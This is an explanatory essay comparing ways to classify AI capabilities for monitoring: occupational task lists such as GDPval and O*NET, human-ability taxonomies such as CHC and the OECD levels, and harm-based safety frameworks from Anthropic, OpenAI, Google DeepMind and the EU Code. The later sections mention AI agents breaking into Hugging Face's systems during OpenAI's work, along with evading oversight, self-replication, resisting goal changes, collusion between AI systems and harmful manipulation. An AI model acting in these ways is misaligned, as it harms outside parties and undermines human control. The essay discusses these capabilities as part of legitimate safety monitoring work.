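where $d_i$ is 1 for a digital task and 0 for any other. Take an occupation with a physical task weighted 0.9 and two digital tasks weighted 0.6 and 0.5. Two thirds of its tasks are digital, but their weighted share is only 1.1 out of 2.0, or 55%, so it fails.

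This process produced 44 occupations that together earn about $3 trillion a year. There are 44 rather than 45 because the list in OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) has only four for retail trade. Those four include private detectives, so the assignment to sectors can look odd. Because the process chose five occupations per sector, concierges qualified under real estate with total pay of $1.8 billion, while an occupation ranked sixth in a better-paid sector would be excluded even if its workers earned ten times as much in total.

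The weights are less reliable than they appear. O*NET had no task ratings for software developers, project management specialists or financial and investment analysts, all of which are in GDPval. For occupations without ratings, Patwardhan and colleagues counted how often each task appeared, which usually means giving all tasks the same weight. They also dropped catch-all categories such as "Computer Occupations, All Other". A monitor worried about hacking would want to include penetration testers, who break into computer systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses, but they fall in that category.

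Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote the tasks, each consisting of a request and a finished piece of work. They matched their requests to O*NET's task statements to make sure the requests covered a range of duties. The full set has 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in all, and OpenAI publicly released five per occupation.

GDPval includes only tasks that can be done on a computer, which limits what its results mean. It leaves out physical work, communication between people, and tasks that need proprietary software or a lot of unwritten knowledge. Registered nurses passed the 60% test, but a GDPval task for a nurse is something like writing a care plan, so a high score for nursing is evidence about nurses' paperwork. Each task also comes with exact instructions, although Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that working out what to do often takes effort in real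 life.

*Joules-to-GDP* (2026) extends the list with GDPWorks, a set of 83 tasks that the data company Snorkel AI created. It adds 36 occupations, including bioinformatics scientists and purchasing managers, for a combined total of 80. Its tasks take experts a median of 4.0 hours, compared with 2.34 for GDPval's public tasks. But 83 tasks provide at most 2.3 per new occupation on average, so the number of occupations covered has grown much faster than the evidence about each one. GDPWorks also loses part of the original selection's appeal because it doesn't weight its occupations by their contribution to GDP.

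### Where a map of jobs falls short

An occupation is a bundle of tasks that suits a human worker, but AI doesn't have to divide work the same way. *Old Maps, New Terrain* (2025), an essay on labor classifications, argues that the task descriptions in these classifications assume human limits on attention, dexterity and thinking. One of its examples is fashion modeling. An image generator can produce a clothing advertisement without anyone posing. A monitor who tested AI on a fashion model's tasks would find that it can't pose, walk or try on clothes, and would conclude that the occupation was safe from automation. The essay describes this as replacing a whole profession in one step, but gives no figures on how often it has happened. The example still shows a flaw in counting tasks, because an employer may care only about the result.

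New kinds of work also enter the list late. O*NET's *Occupation Data* shows that the list of occupations last changed in release 25.1 in late 2020, two years before ChatGPT. O*NET explained at the time that 53 occupations in that release would use data from older occupations until new surveys could replace it. The task lists change faster. O*NET's *Appendix 4. Content Updates Since Release 4.0* reports that one release added drone-related tasks to 55 occupations after a search that combined AI with human experts. The task lists may still be too slow or too coarse for fast-moving fields, and Epoch AI has drawn up its own finer list for AI research. The delay does help monitoring in one way, because a list of occupations unchanged for almost six years is a good basis for a trend line.

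Most unpaid activities resemble some paid job, so the capabilities they require usually have a category. Asking a chatbot for marriage advice fits under counseling, helping a child with homework under tutoring, and cleaning one's own floors under cleaning. These activities are harder to weight, because wages measure only paid work. If far more people seek advice from friends than from counselors, an index weighted by wages will understate how much an AI system that gives good advice could change their lives.

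Wage weights can also shrink as a result of AI progress. Suppose AI becomes good at translation and employers dismiss most of their translators. Translators' total wages fall, so an index that uses current wages gives translation less weight just when AI's ability to translate has proved important. A monitor can avoid this by fixing the weights at their values in an earlier year, but fixed weights gradually become out of date as the economy changes.

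The most serious gap for safety is that the list has no occupations for harmful uses, because people don't tell government surveys that they build biological weapons or run scams. The necessary skills are listed, but scattered among microbiologists, chemists and salespeople. Penetration testers do much the same things as criminal hackers, and O*NET includes the task "Identify security system weaknesses, using penetration tests." But that task is weighted by the wages of people who do it legally, not by the damage an attacker could do with the same capability. A model could therefore become a far more dangerous hacker while an index of economically valuable work rose by a fraction of a point.

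### Proposals to rebuild the list

*Old Maps, New Terrain* proposes keeping the detailed tasks, the hierarchy and the links to official statistics. It calls for new categories for work that exists only because of AI, such as producing synthetic media or supervising an AI system's output, but doesn't supply them. It also proposes a modular list that people can revise as AI changes. Frequent revision would add new work sooner but make trend lines less stable. Finally, it proposes a way for workers to indicate which tasks they want to automate and which they want to keep. Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), whose study is included in the O*NET review, tried something similar. They asked workers how much they wanted to automate 844 O*NET tasks, and separately asked AI experts what was feasible. Workers' preferences are important for policy but don't show what AI can do, so the two sets of answers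 should stay separate.

The O*NET programme plans a more modest update, which will expand its list of working conditions from 57 elements to 81, adding elements such as remote work, digital collaboration and electronic monitoring. The longer list will describe modern jobs better, but it won't add any capabilities to test.

Cai, YeckehZaare and colleagues (2026), in *Where can AI be used?*, rearranged the list. Many O*NET tasks are compound, such as "Acquire, distribute, and store supplies." They used a language model to split these into verb-object pairs, such as acquiring supplies, distributing supplies and storing supplies. This produced 40,825 pairs, but only 15,989 were distinct, because many occupations share activities.

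The researchers then arranged these activities in a tree. They used WordNet, a database of word meanings, to place specific verbs under more general ones, and edited the result by hand. For example, WordNet puts typing under writing, but they moved it because a person can type numbers or nonsense. The top level of the tree has three kinds of activity: acting on information ("Think"), acting on physical objects ("Do") and acting with others ("Interact"). One O*NET task in laboratory work is to select a method for making chromosome pairs identifiable. It appears under "Select method", which is part of "Decide", then "Create information", then "Think". The tree therefore groups it with other decisions instead of other laboratory duties.

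The purpose of the tree is *inheritance*. Cai and colleagues assume that if AI can do a general activity, it can probably do the more specific ones below it, unless there is evidence against a particular case. For example, AI may be good at writing in general but a poor choice for writing a personal love letter. The tree can also suggest uses that would be hard to find in a list of jobs. If someone built a robot that could dress people, a search for "Dress" would turn up patients, children, shop mannequins and corpses, which belong to four very different lines of work.

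To see where AI is in use, Cai and colleagues placed 13,275 AI applications and 20.8 million robots in the tree. They found that 1.6% of the activities accounted for over 60% of the estimated market value. In one branch for creating information, 123 of 222 specific activities had no application. This doesn't prove that AI can't do them, since an application may not be profitable or nobody may have thought of it yet. A product can also be on sale without working well. The map therefore shows where people have built products, which is related to capability but doesn't measure it.

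Cai and colleagues also suggest using the tree as a checklist for risks. Under "Provide information" they put help with making nuclear or biological weapons, and under "Sell" they put chatbots that recommend products without naming their sponsors. The tree therefore has categories that can include harmful uses, which a list of occupations lacks. But the same category covers instructions for making a weapon and for baking a cake, and the tree doesn't mark either as more dangerous. Somebody would still have to judge the danger of each activity. The specific activities also all come from O*NET, so those that nobody does as a job are still likely to be missing.

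Inheritance is the project's boldest assumption, and the researchers have left testing it to future work. It would fail for a model with a jagged profile, which could be excellent at most kinds of analysis and fail at one that seems easier. The tree also groups activities mainly by the meaning of their verbs, so it can group selecting a laboratory method, which may require specialist knowledge and careful reasoning, with selecting a paint color, which may require little of either. Success at one is weak evidence of success at the other unless they draw on the same abilities.

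## Dividing by human mental ability

A division by mental ability would separate choosing a laboratory method from choosing a paint color, because the first requires careful reasoning and the second little more than eyesight and taste. It would also group tasks from unrelated jobs. A person who has trouble keeping a phone number in mind will probably also struggle with mental arithmetic and long spoken directions, since all three rely on short-term memory. If AI abilities carry over between tasks in this way, a monitor could test a few of them and predict how a system will do on thousands of untested tasks.

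Benchmark subjects and occupations offer much weaker grounds for such predictions. Developers build the benchmarks they find useful, and employers bundle tasks into jobs that suit their workers. Psychologists, by contrast, have spent more than a century giving people tests, checking which scores rise and fall together, and revising their categories to match. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, also argues that a list of abilities is easier to understand than a list of work tasks, because a modern economy has thousands or tens of thousands of distinct tasks but relatively few basic abilities. It adds that human abilities change very little, so the categories can stay the same while AI advances.

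### How factor analysis produces a hierarchy

Suppose 1,000 people take four tests, two of vocabulary and two of reasoning about shapes. A psychologist calculates the correlation between scores on each pair of tests, where 1 means a perfect positive linear relationship and 0 means no linear relationship. The two vocabulary tests correlate at 0.64, and so do the two shape tests. Each vocabulary test correlates with each shape test at only 0.32.

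Factor analysis accounts for such a pattern by assuming that each test reflects a hidden quantity, or *factor*:

$$x_j = \lambda_j f + e_j$$

Here $x_j$ is a person's score on test $j$, and $f$ is that person's level on the factor. The *loading* $\lambda_j$ is how closely the test follows the factor, and $e_j$ covers luck and anything peculiar to the test. With scores and factors on a common scale, two tests of the same factor should correlate at the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.8 fit both pairs, since 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. But if all four tests reflected a single factor this closely, every pair would correlate at 0.64, so the psychologist needs two factors. The correlation of 0.32 between a vocabulary test and a shape test equals 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8, so the two factors correlate at 0.5.

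People with large vocabularies also tend to reason better about shapes. With enough correlated factors, the psychologist can repeat the analysis on the factors instead of the tests and look for a more general factor behind them.

Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory (CHC) arranges mental abilities in three levels. Psychologists infer narrow abilities, such as induction (finding the rule behind a set of examples), from correlations between test scores. They infer about ten broad abilities, such as visual processing, from correlations between the narrow ones, and one general factor from correlations between the broad ones. Raymond Cattell and John Horn contributed the distinction between reasoning about new problems and using acquired knowledge. John Carroll set out the three levels in *Human Cognitive Abilities* (1993), after reanalyzing more than 460 sets of test results.

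Psychologists must use their judgment to choose the tests, decide how many factors to keep and name them. Canivez and Youngstrom, in *Challenges to the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory* (2019), question how much the broad abilities add to the general factor. Factor analysis also relies on differences between people, so it can't detect an ability that everyone has to the same degree, which is one reason to ask later whether these categories suit machines.

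### Ten domains and one score

The most direct use of CHC for AI is a definition of *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), a loose term for AI that is as broadly capable as a person. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult." The paper uses CHC because almost all major intelligence tests that psychologists give to one person at a time now follow it, openly or implicitly. Its co-author Kevin McGrew is among the theory's main developers.

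They adapted the broad abilities into ten domains worth 10 percentage points each, and a system that scored 100% would count as AGI. They then scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

| Domain | What it includes | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, clear prose, correct English | 6 | 10 |
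| Mathematics | Arithmetic through calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information and experiences | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling ideas fluently without inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
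| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4. Ten of those points came from seeing and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored zero, and another 13 came from reasoning and mathematics. Long-term storage, retrieval and speed contributed none.

Each domain contains several narrow abilities, 47 in all, worth between one and six points each. These weights deserve as much attention as the equal weights of the domains. Planning is worth one point, the same as moving a mouse pointer quickly, while avoiding made-up answers is worth four. Someone monitoring AI who worried about systems acting on their own would probably want planning to count for more than one percent of the total.

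Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks instead of a fixed set of questions, so an assessor can use whatever tests are best at the time, or simply try the system and judge the results. This should help the definition outlast any one benchmark, and it makes it harder for developers to raise a score by training on the answers. But it also means, as Hendrycks and colleagues accept, that two careful assessors could score the same model differently. A difference of two or three points between assessments by different people would therefore be weak evidence of progress.

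Testing narrow abilities can expose workarounds that an ordinary task would hide. For example, a model that can't remember a codebase from one day to the next may still do an excellent afternoon's work if a programmer pastes the entire codebase into its context window, the text it can take in at once. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this method becomes expensive and eventually fails on projects that depend on weeks of accumulated experience. They similarly argue that web search can conceal a model's unreliable recall. A monitor should care how a model finishes a task, even if an employer may not, because the workaround helps predict which longer tasks the model will fail.

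Both models are now well out of date, and an August 2026 copy of the project's website gives scores only for these two. The 57% is therefore best treated as a worked example from 2025, not as an estimate of how close current AI is to Hendrycks and colleagues' definition.

### Measuring AI against a sample of people

Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI with a well-educated adult but don't report giving the same tests to a sample of adults. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a framework that would give AI and a sample of adults the same tests. It also has ten categories, which they call faculties. They drew these from experiments, brain imaging, studies of patients and computer models of the mind, so the list doesn't depend on factor analysis alone.

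Eight of the faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. *Metacognition* is a system's knowledge of its own thinking and its ability to monitor and control that thinking. *Executive functions*, such as planning and suppressing unhelpful responses, support the pursuit of goals. The other two faculties, problem solving and social cognition, are composite, meaning they require several basic faculties to work together.

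The evaluation has three stages:

1. Testers give the AI system a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, vary in difficulty and format, and isolate particular abilities as far as possible. An independent party should check both the tasks and the results.
2. A large sample of adults does the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools. The sample should represent the adult population with at least the equivalent of a high school education.
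3. For each faculty, the testers calculate what percentage of the people the system outperformed. The ten percentages form its cognitive profile.

Percentages of people are easier to interpret than points, but reading them across all ten faculties requires care. According to Burnell and colleagues, a system above the human median in every faculty would match the capabilities of at least half the sample. That is true of each faculty separately, but far fewer people would match the whole profile. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. If every pair correlated at 0.5, as the two factors did in the earlier example, and scores were normally distributed, about one in eleven would be. A system merely above the median in every faculty would therefore be a better all-rounder than most people.

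Once a system outperforms everyone in the sample, further progress can't raise its percentage on the scale, so tracking superhuman abilities would require another measure.

The framework is still mostly a plan. Its published profiles describe three hypothetical systems, and Burnell and colleagues acknowledge large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Even for faculties with good benchmarks, many of the questions are public, so models may have seen them in training. DeepMind is working with academic researchers on private tests to fill these gaps. Until those tests exist, a monitor could fill in only part of the profile with much confidence. The missing parts include learning, which would let a system improve at a job after starting it.

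Burnell and colleagues also differ from Hendrycks and colleagues about workarounds. They define faculties by what a system accomplishes, regardless of how, and would test the whole product, including its built-in tools. An assistant that saved notes on every conversation and searched them later could then do well on memory. Hendrycks and colleagues would be more inclined to treat the search as hiding a missing ability. Testing the whole product seems right for predicting what users will get, but it can make it unclear which ability the test measures. Burnell and colleagues concede that a system that looks up a historical date online demonstrates search and not memory. Giving the human participants a search engine makes the comparison fair, though the test no longer measures their memory either.

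The claim that abilities predict performance on untested tasks also needs more evidence. Burnell and colleagues plausibly suggest that a system that can't plan should struggle with long projects, and that one with poor social understanding should struggle with complicated human interactions. But they say that researchers still have to demonstrate these relationships, and that ability tests can't replace trying a system in the setting where people will use it. ADeLe, the project that rates the abilities each test item demands, is one attempt to make such predictions testable.

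### The OECD's five levels

The OECD has a more descriptive system, intended for policymakers who don't want to interpret test scores. It covers robots and specialized programs as well as language models. The OECD released a trial version on June 3, 2025, leaving out a draft indicator for consciousness. Two of the nine released indicators, manipulation (handling objects) and robotic intelligence, cover physical action. Five more cover vision, language, creativity, problem solving and social interaction. The last two are broader. One combines knowledge, learning and memory, and the other combines metacognition and critical thinking. More than 50 experts contributed over five years, according to the OECD's summary.

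Each indicator has five levels. Level 1 describes problems that AI solved long ago, and level 5 describes AI that reproduces every aspect of the human ability. On the language scale, typical tasks are keyword search at level 1 and analyzing the grammar of a sentence at level 2. Level 3 systems reliably interpret and produce meaning, and can do tasks such as scoring essays. Level 4 adds a good grasp of context and support for languages with little written material. A level 5 system could learn any language from a small amount of data and would understand style, tone and humor. The OECD puts ChatGPT at roughly level 3, although it gives dialogue as a typical level 4 task.

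The experts rated the AI of November 2024 at level 3 for language; creativity; vision; and knowledge, learning and memory, and at level 2 for the other five abilities. The ratings cluster partly because the experts put past achievements at the bottom of the scales and remaining difficulties at the top, so the AI of the day was bound to end up near the middle. Level 3 ratings in both vision and creativity don't mean that AI was equally close to human performance in the two.

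The nine ratings also draw on the best abilities of several systems, which nobody had combined into one. Creativity reached level 3 because of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and other board games and found surprising strategies, while the OECD considered language models typical of level 2. In problem solving, the level 2 rating came from specialized planning programs. Language models could understand problems in everyday language, a level 3 skill, but were closer to level 1 in the kinds of problems they could handle. Combining systems this way makes sense if the question is what any AI can do, but a reader might easily assume that one system had all nine ratings at once.

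Even a single rating can combine very different abilities. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and AIBO, Sony's robot dog, both reached level 2 in social interaction. GPT-4o had a strong social memory but no body and no sense of identity. AIBO had a body and a basic identity but was much worse at solving social problems. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) lists 42 dimensions across the nine indicators, so one rating per indicator can't show which dimensions limit a system.

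The rule for awarding a level is also unclear. In one chapter the OECD requires a system to have "most aspects" of a level, and in another it says that AI at a given level can reproduce all of them. This affects the language rating, because the experts gave language models a 3 despite their weak analytical reasoning and tendency to invent facts. The experts relied on their own judgment where formal tests were missing, as they largely were for creativity and social interaction. The scales also differ in whether they compare AI with average people or experts, which the OECD intends to clarify.

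Some of the indicators overlap. Language models should stop inventing facts at level 5 on the knowledge scale, but the ability to evaluate knowledge critically appears at level 3 on the metacognition scale, and critical thinking appears at level 5 on the language scale. One technical advance could therefore raise one indicator and leave the other two unchanged, although all three describe much the same weakness. The OECD recognizes the inconsistency and may correct it in a later version.

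The OECD's *From PISA to AI* said that the ratings needed updating for the systems of 2025 and announced an update for early 2026. In February 2026, Hobbs and colleagues were still using the late 2024 ratings as their baseline for 2025. Their paper reports that AI reached the gold medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, but its baseline for problem solving remains at level 2. The medal wouldn't by itself justify a higher rating, because the problem-solving scale also requires common sense and social reasoning. Even so, ratings from 2024 are a poor guide to current AI. The ratings matter beyond the original report because other work uses the indicators, including *The OECD AI exposure measure*, which relates AI's abilities to occupations.

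### Where the borders differ

All three schemes start from research on people, but they disagree about what deserves a category.

| Ability | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | A domain | Measured across all faculties, but not a faculty | No indicator; time pressure is part of manipulation |
| Creativity | No domain; producing many ideas counts as memory retrieval | No faculty; related abilities fall under executive functions, memory and problem solving | An indicator |
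| Robotics | Excluded | Control of a body or robot is part of generation | Two indicators: manipulation and robotic intelligence |
| Memory | Three domains | One faculty, separate from learning | One indicator, shared with knowledge and learning |
| Mathematics | A domain | No faculty; mathematical knowledge is part of memory | Part of problem solving |
| Social ability | Spread across knowledge, reasoning and vision | A composite faculty | An indicator |
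| Metacognition | No domain | A faculty | An indicator, shared with critical thinking |

Many of these differences come from the purpose of each list. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude physical skills because they want to measure the mind rather than a robot's motors and sensors. That is reasonable for a definition of intelligence, but a breakthrough in robotic hands would leave their score unchanged. Burnell and colleagues doubt that anyone can measure creativity objectively, since people disagree about what makes a new idea good. The OECD includes an indicator for creativity anyway, while admitting that no comprehensive test exists.

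Burnell and colleagues don't count speed as a faculty because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. GPT-5 earned three of the ten points for speed, so full marks would have raised its total score from 57% to 64% without improving its results in any other domain. It would have had to handle images and sound better to earn some of the missing points, but it could have earned others by running on faster chips, with no change to the model. Still, speed can determine whether an ability is useful, as when a self-driving car recognizes a pedestrian two seconds too late.

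Memory has an even larger effect on the total. Hendrycks and colleagues give it three domains, or 30% of the score, and GPT-5 earned only eight of those 30 points. The OECD has a single category that includes memory, and so do Burnell and colleagues, though they draw its borders differently. Suppose an assessor merges the three memory domains into one by averaging their scores, then gives the eight remaining domains equal weight. With each domain scored out of 10, GPT-5's average becomes

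$$\frac{9+10+10+7+4+6+3+\frac{4+0+4}{3}}{8} \approx 6.46$$

GPT-5's total therefore rises from 57% to 64.6%, although its test results are the same. Memory, its greatest weakness, now makes up 12.5% of the total instead of 30%. GPT-4 rises only from 27% to 28.75%, because it was weak in most other domains too. The apparent progress between the two models grows from 30 points to almost 36.

Merging other domains can instead lower the total. Knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics are all learned at school, and GPT-5 did very well in each. If the assessor merges those three and leaves memory unchanged, GPT-5's total falls to 47.1%. The same results can therefore give a score of 47%, 57% or 65%, depending on which abilities the assessor considers separate.

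Human abilities may be as stable as the OECD suggests, but psychologists have changed how they group them, so CHC can't fully settle which grouping is right. The theory treated long-term storage and retrieval as one broad ability until Schneider and McGrew separated them in a 2018 revision. Merging only those two would give GPT-5 a score of 61.1%.

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable. They also warn that a system could score 90% while having no long-term memory storage, which would severely limit what it could do, so they recommend publishing the score for each domain along with the total. Readers who prefer a different grouping can then recalculate the total.

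## Dividing by the harm a capability could enable

Dividing capabilities by harm starts from decisions such as whether to release GPT-5. That decision depends on whether the model could help someone do serious damage and which safeguards would prevent it, so knowing whether its total was 47% or 65% would help little. Testing costs money and delays products, and is worth doing only if somebody acts on the results. Each category should therefore correspond to an action that a developer or government might take.

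The central table of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary plan for preventing AI catastrophes, pairs each dangerous capability with the safeguards Anthropic plans for it. If a model could help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic will keep automatic filters on the model's conversations, control who is exempt from them, and pay people who find ways around them. If AI could automate the work of a large research team, most of the safeguards apply to the company itself, such as logging all critical AI development work and researching better protection against the world's best-funded attackers. A list of mental abilities might file both capabilities under "reasoning", and a monitor who saw the reasoning score rise wouldn't know whether to improve the conversation filters or the company's security.

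### From a harm to a category

A developer can derive a category in five steps:

1. Choose a harm severe enough to justify special precautions, such as an attack that kills thousands of people.
2. Describe the pathways to that harm, including who might cause it and what they would have to do.
3. Find the obstacle that stops most of those people today, such as a lack of expertise, money, materials or time.
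4. Identify the AI capability that would remove the obstacle.
5. Decide how strong the capability must be before it changes the risk. This level is the threshold, and reaching it triggers the safeguards.

One subject can need two categories if different obstacles hold back different people. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The first concerns people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree, who lack the skill to make even a known type of weapon. The second concerns a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs that wants to develop a new weapon, but would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. A model could cross the first threshold long before the second, and a single score for biology would hide that difference. The second threshold also requires safeguards that can withstand much more capable adversaries.

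The third step can also justify leaving something out. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in May 2026 to meet European and Californian rules, points out that a nuclear weapon requires fissile material and specialized equipment as well as classified knowledge. A model that could explain nuclear physics in depth would still not provide the material or equipment. OpenAI therefore builds its safeguards mainly against biological and chemical threats, though it continues to study nuclear and radiological ones.

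Measuring how much a model helps also requires a baseline. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021. For new weapons, Anthropic imagines a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The old dates are deliberate and sensible, because if assessors compared each model only with the one released a few months earlier, every model might seem to add little, even after the total help had become enormous.

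### What the main lists contain

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three domains, called Tracked Categories. OpenAI promised in August 2026 to "evolve" the framework, but its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, used the same three. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current in early December, has four thresholds. The third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) sets "critical capability levels" in several domains.

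The EU also has a list, in its *Code of Practice* for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, which developers can choose to follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code names four "systemic risks" that developers of the most advanced models must always assess.

| Harm | OpenAI (April 2025) | Anthropic (July 2026) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) | EU Code (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
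| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack | Biological and chemical | Known chemical and biological weapons; new ones | All four weapon types | All four weapon types |
| Cyberattack | Cybersecurity | None | Cyber | Cyber offence |
| AI progress too fast to manage | AI self-improvement | Automated research in key domains | Machine learning research | No separate risk, but a listed capability |
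| AI acting against human control | None | Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Reasoning that could undermine human control | Loss of control |
| Manipulation of people | None | None | Harmful manipulation | Harmful manipulation |

Only weapons appear in every column. The most surprising gap is cyberattacks in Anthropic's policy. Because of this gap, even an alarming hacking result wouldn't cross a threshold in the policy. The empty cell doesn't prove that Anthropic ignores cyberattacks, because the company limits this policy to the catastrophic risks it prioritizes most and deals with others elsewhere.

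A category can also be broader than the tests used to monitor it. Anthropic's research category covers energy, robotics and weapons development as well as AI, but its evaluations currently look only at AI research. Anthropic argues that AI is probably strongest in this area, that progress here is easier to assess, and that faster AI research could make all the other threats arrive sooner. These are good reasons to start with AI research, but the tests might miss a model that could transform weapons development without being much use for AI research.

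The EU Code supplements its four risks with longer lists of what could cause them. The capabilities include some that are dangerous in an obvious way, such as offensive hacking, helping people acquire weapons, manipulation, evading human oversight and self-replication. Others are useful in almost any job:

- operating autonomously
- learning new tasks
- planning over long periods
- using tools
- handling images and sound as well as text
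- controlling physical systems

A separate list covers propensities, including making up facts, discriminatory bias, unreliable performance, disregard for the law, resistance to goal changes, and collusion with other AI systems. The study *Bench-2-CoP* found that public benchmarks test some entries on these lists heavily and others hardly at all.

Including general capabilities makes the EU lists less tidy but more useful for early warning. Long-term planning could contribute to a cyberattack, a manipulation campaign or a loss of control. A developer who tracked only the four risks might not notice that planning had improved until three of them rose at once.

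The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, has headings for chemistry and biology, cyber security, loss of control and societal impacts. It also has headings for safeguards and open-source models, which aren't capabilities. A government needs to know about these two because a dangerous capability matters more if users can easily get around the filters, or if anyone can download a model that has it.

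### The dispute over persuasion

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion. A model would have reached the top level, "Critical", if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interests. OpenAI removed the persuasion category in April 2025.

The new version required a risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it involves thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It concluded that persuasion didn't meet these criteria. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI would instead rely on its terms of service, which restrict political campaigning and lobbying, and on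 watching for misuse after release.

The criteria explain the decision fairly well. A campaign of lies could swing an election and do great damage, but the damage would be hard to measure in deaths or dollars or to attribute to a particular model, and it might build up over years. But a risk has to meet all five criteria, so a plausible and severe harm can be left off the list because it is slow or hard to measure.

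Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found OpenAI's argument unconvincing. He accepted that society as a whole has to respond to many aspects of persuasion, but didn't think this excused OpenAI from tracking it. The old Critical level, which described a system that could talk almost anyone into almost anything, supports his objection. Such a system could persuade an engineer to hand over a password or an official to ignore a warning, and these dangers have little to do with elections.

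Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a level for harmful manipulation in September 2025. It covers models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations, likely causing severe harm. Google DeepMind described the addition as putting into practice its earlier research on how generative AI manipulates people. If researchers can identify and test the mechanisms of manipulation, the capability is easier to measure before release, which weakens one possible reason for leaving it out.

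OpenAI then returned manipulation to one of its lists, the Frontier Governance Framework, because the EU Code includes it. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and defines no levels for it, although it defines three each for cyber offense, weapons and loss of control. It still argues that monitoring after release is often a better response than testing beforehand.

OpenAI's argument has merit for influence operations. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) described state media outlets, propaganda offices and commercial firms that had used its Claude models to run networks of fake accounts and invented news sites. The damage in such cases depends heavily on false identities and volume. A test of whether Claude can change a volunteer's mind in conversation would be a poor measure of either, and any model that writes fluently could supply the text. Anthropic responded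 by gathering its rules against deceptive campaigns into one section of its usage policy, without adding a capability threshold.

Monitoring after release works less well for a model that manipulates one person over a long series of conversations. Each message might look harmless, and the developer might never learn what the person did as a result. Monitoring also fails if people can download the model and run it on their own computers. "Persuasion" therefore covers at least two capabilities that call for different actions. Developers can address mass production of deceptive content mostly through monitoring, but they should want to find out before release whether a model is unusually good at changing individual minds. A division by harm should put these capabilities in separate categories.

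### Two categories that led to action

OpenAI's cybersecurity category has already changed how the company trains its models. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026), OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it hadn't yet released. It began monitoring all use of Astra with tools, including use outside training and testing.

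OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* on August 18, 2026. By then, the company had paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts at tasks) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra met the threshold. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

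The category accounts for only one of the two reasons OpenAI gave for slowing down. The other was an incident in which its own agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The framework also left many decisions to the last minute. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, had pointed out that OpenAI hadn't yet specified its response to Critical capabilities. OpenAI could use the category to decide when to act, but it was still defining and introducing stronger security rules in August 2026.

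A Critical rating doesn't prevent a release, either. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's November assessment that both models met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and the lower "High" threshold for biology and chemistry. Astra was also the first model OpenAI released at the High level for AI self-improvement. OpenAI released both models with what it called its strongest safeguards yet.

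Anthropic counts the threshold for its research category as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also counts the threshold as met if AI progress has accelerated dramatically, probably because AI is doing more of the research.

The second case has a fairly exact test. Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress at twice the rate it would otherwise expect, and at twice the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. It must also be plausible that automated research is responsible for much of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power. Doubling here means making two years' progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve by a factor of three:

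$$\text{normal year: } 3 \times 3 = 9 \qquad\qquad \text{year at double the rate: } 9 \times 9 = 81$$

The faster year must therefore multiply effective computing power by 81 instead of 18. Doubling the researchers' productivity might not be enough, because experiments also need computing time.

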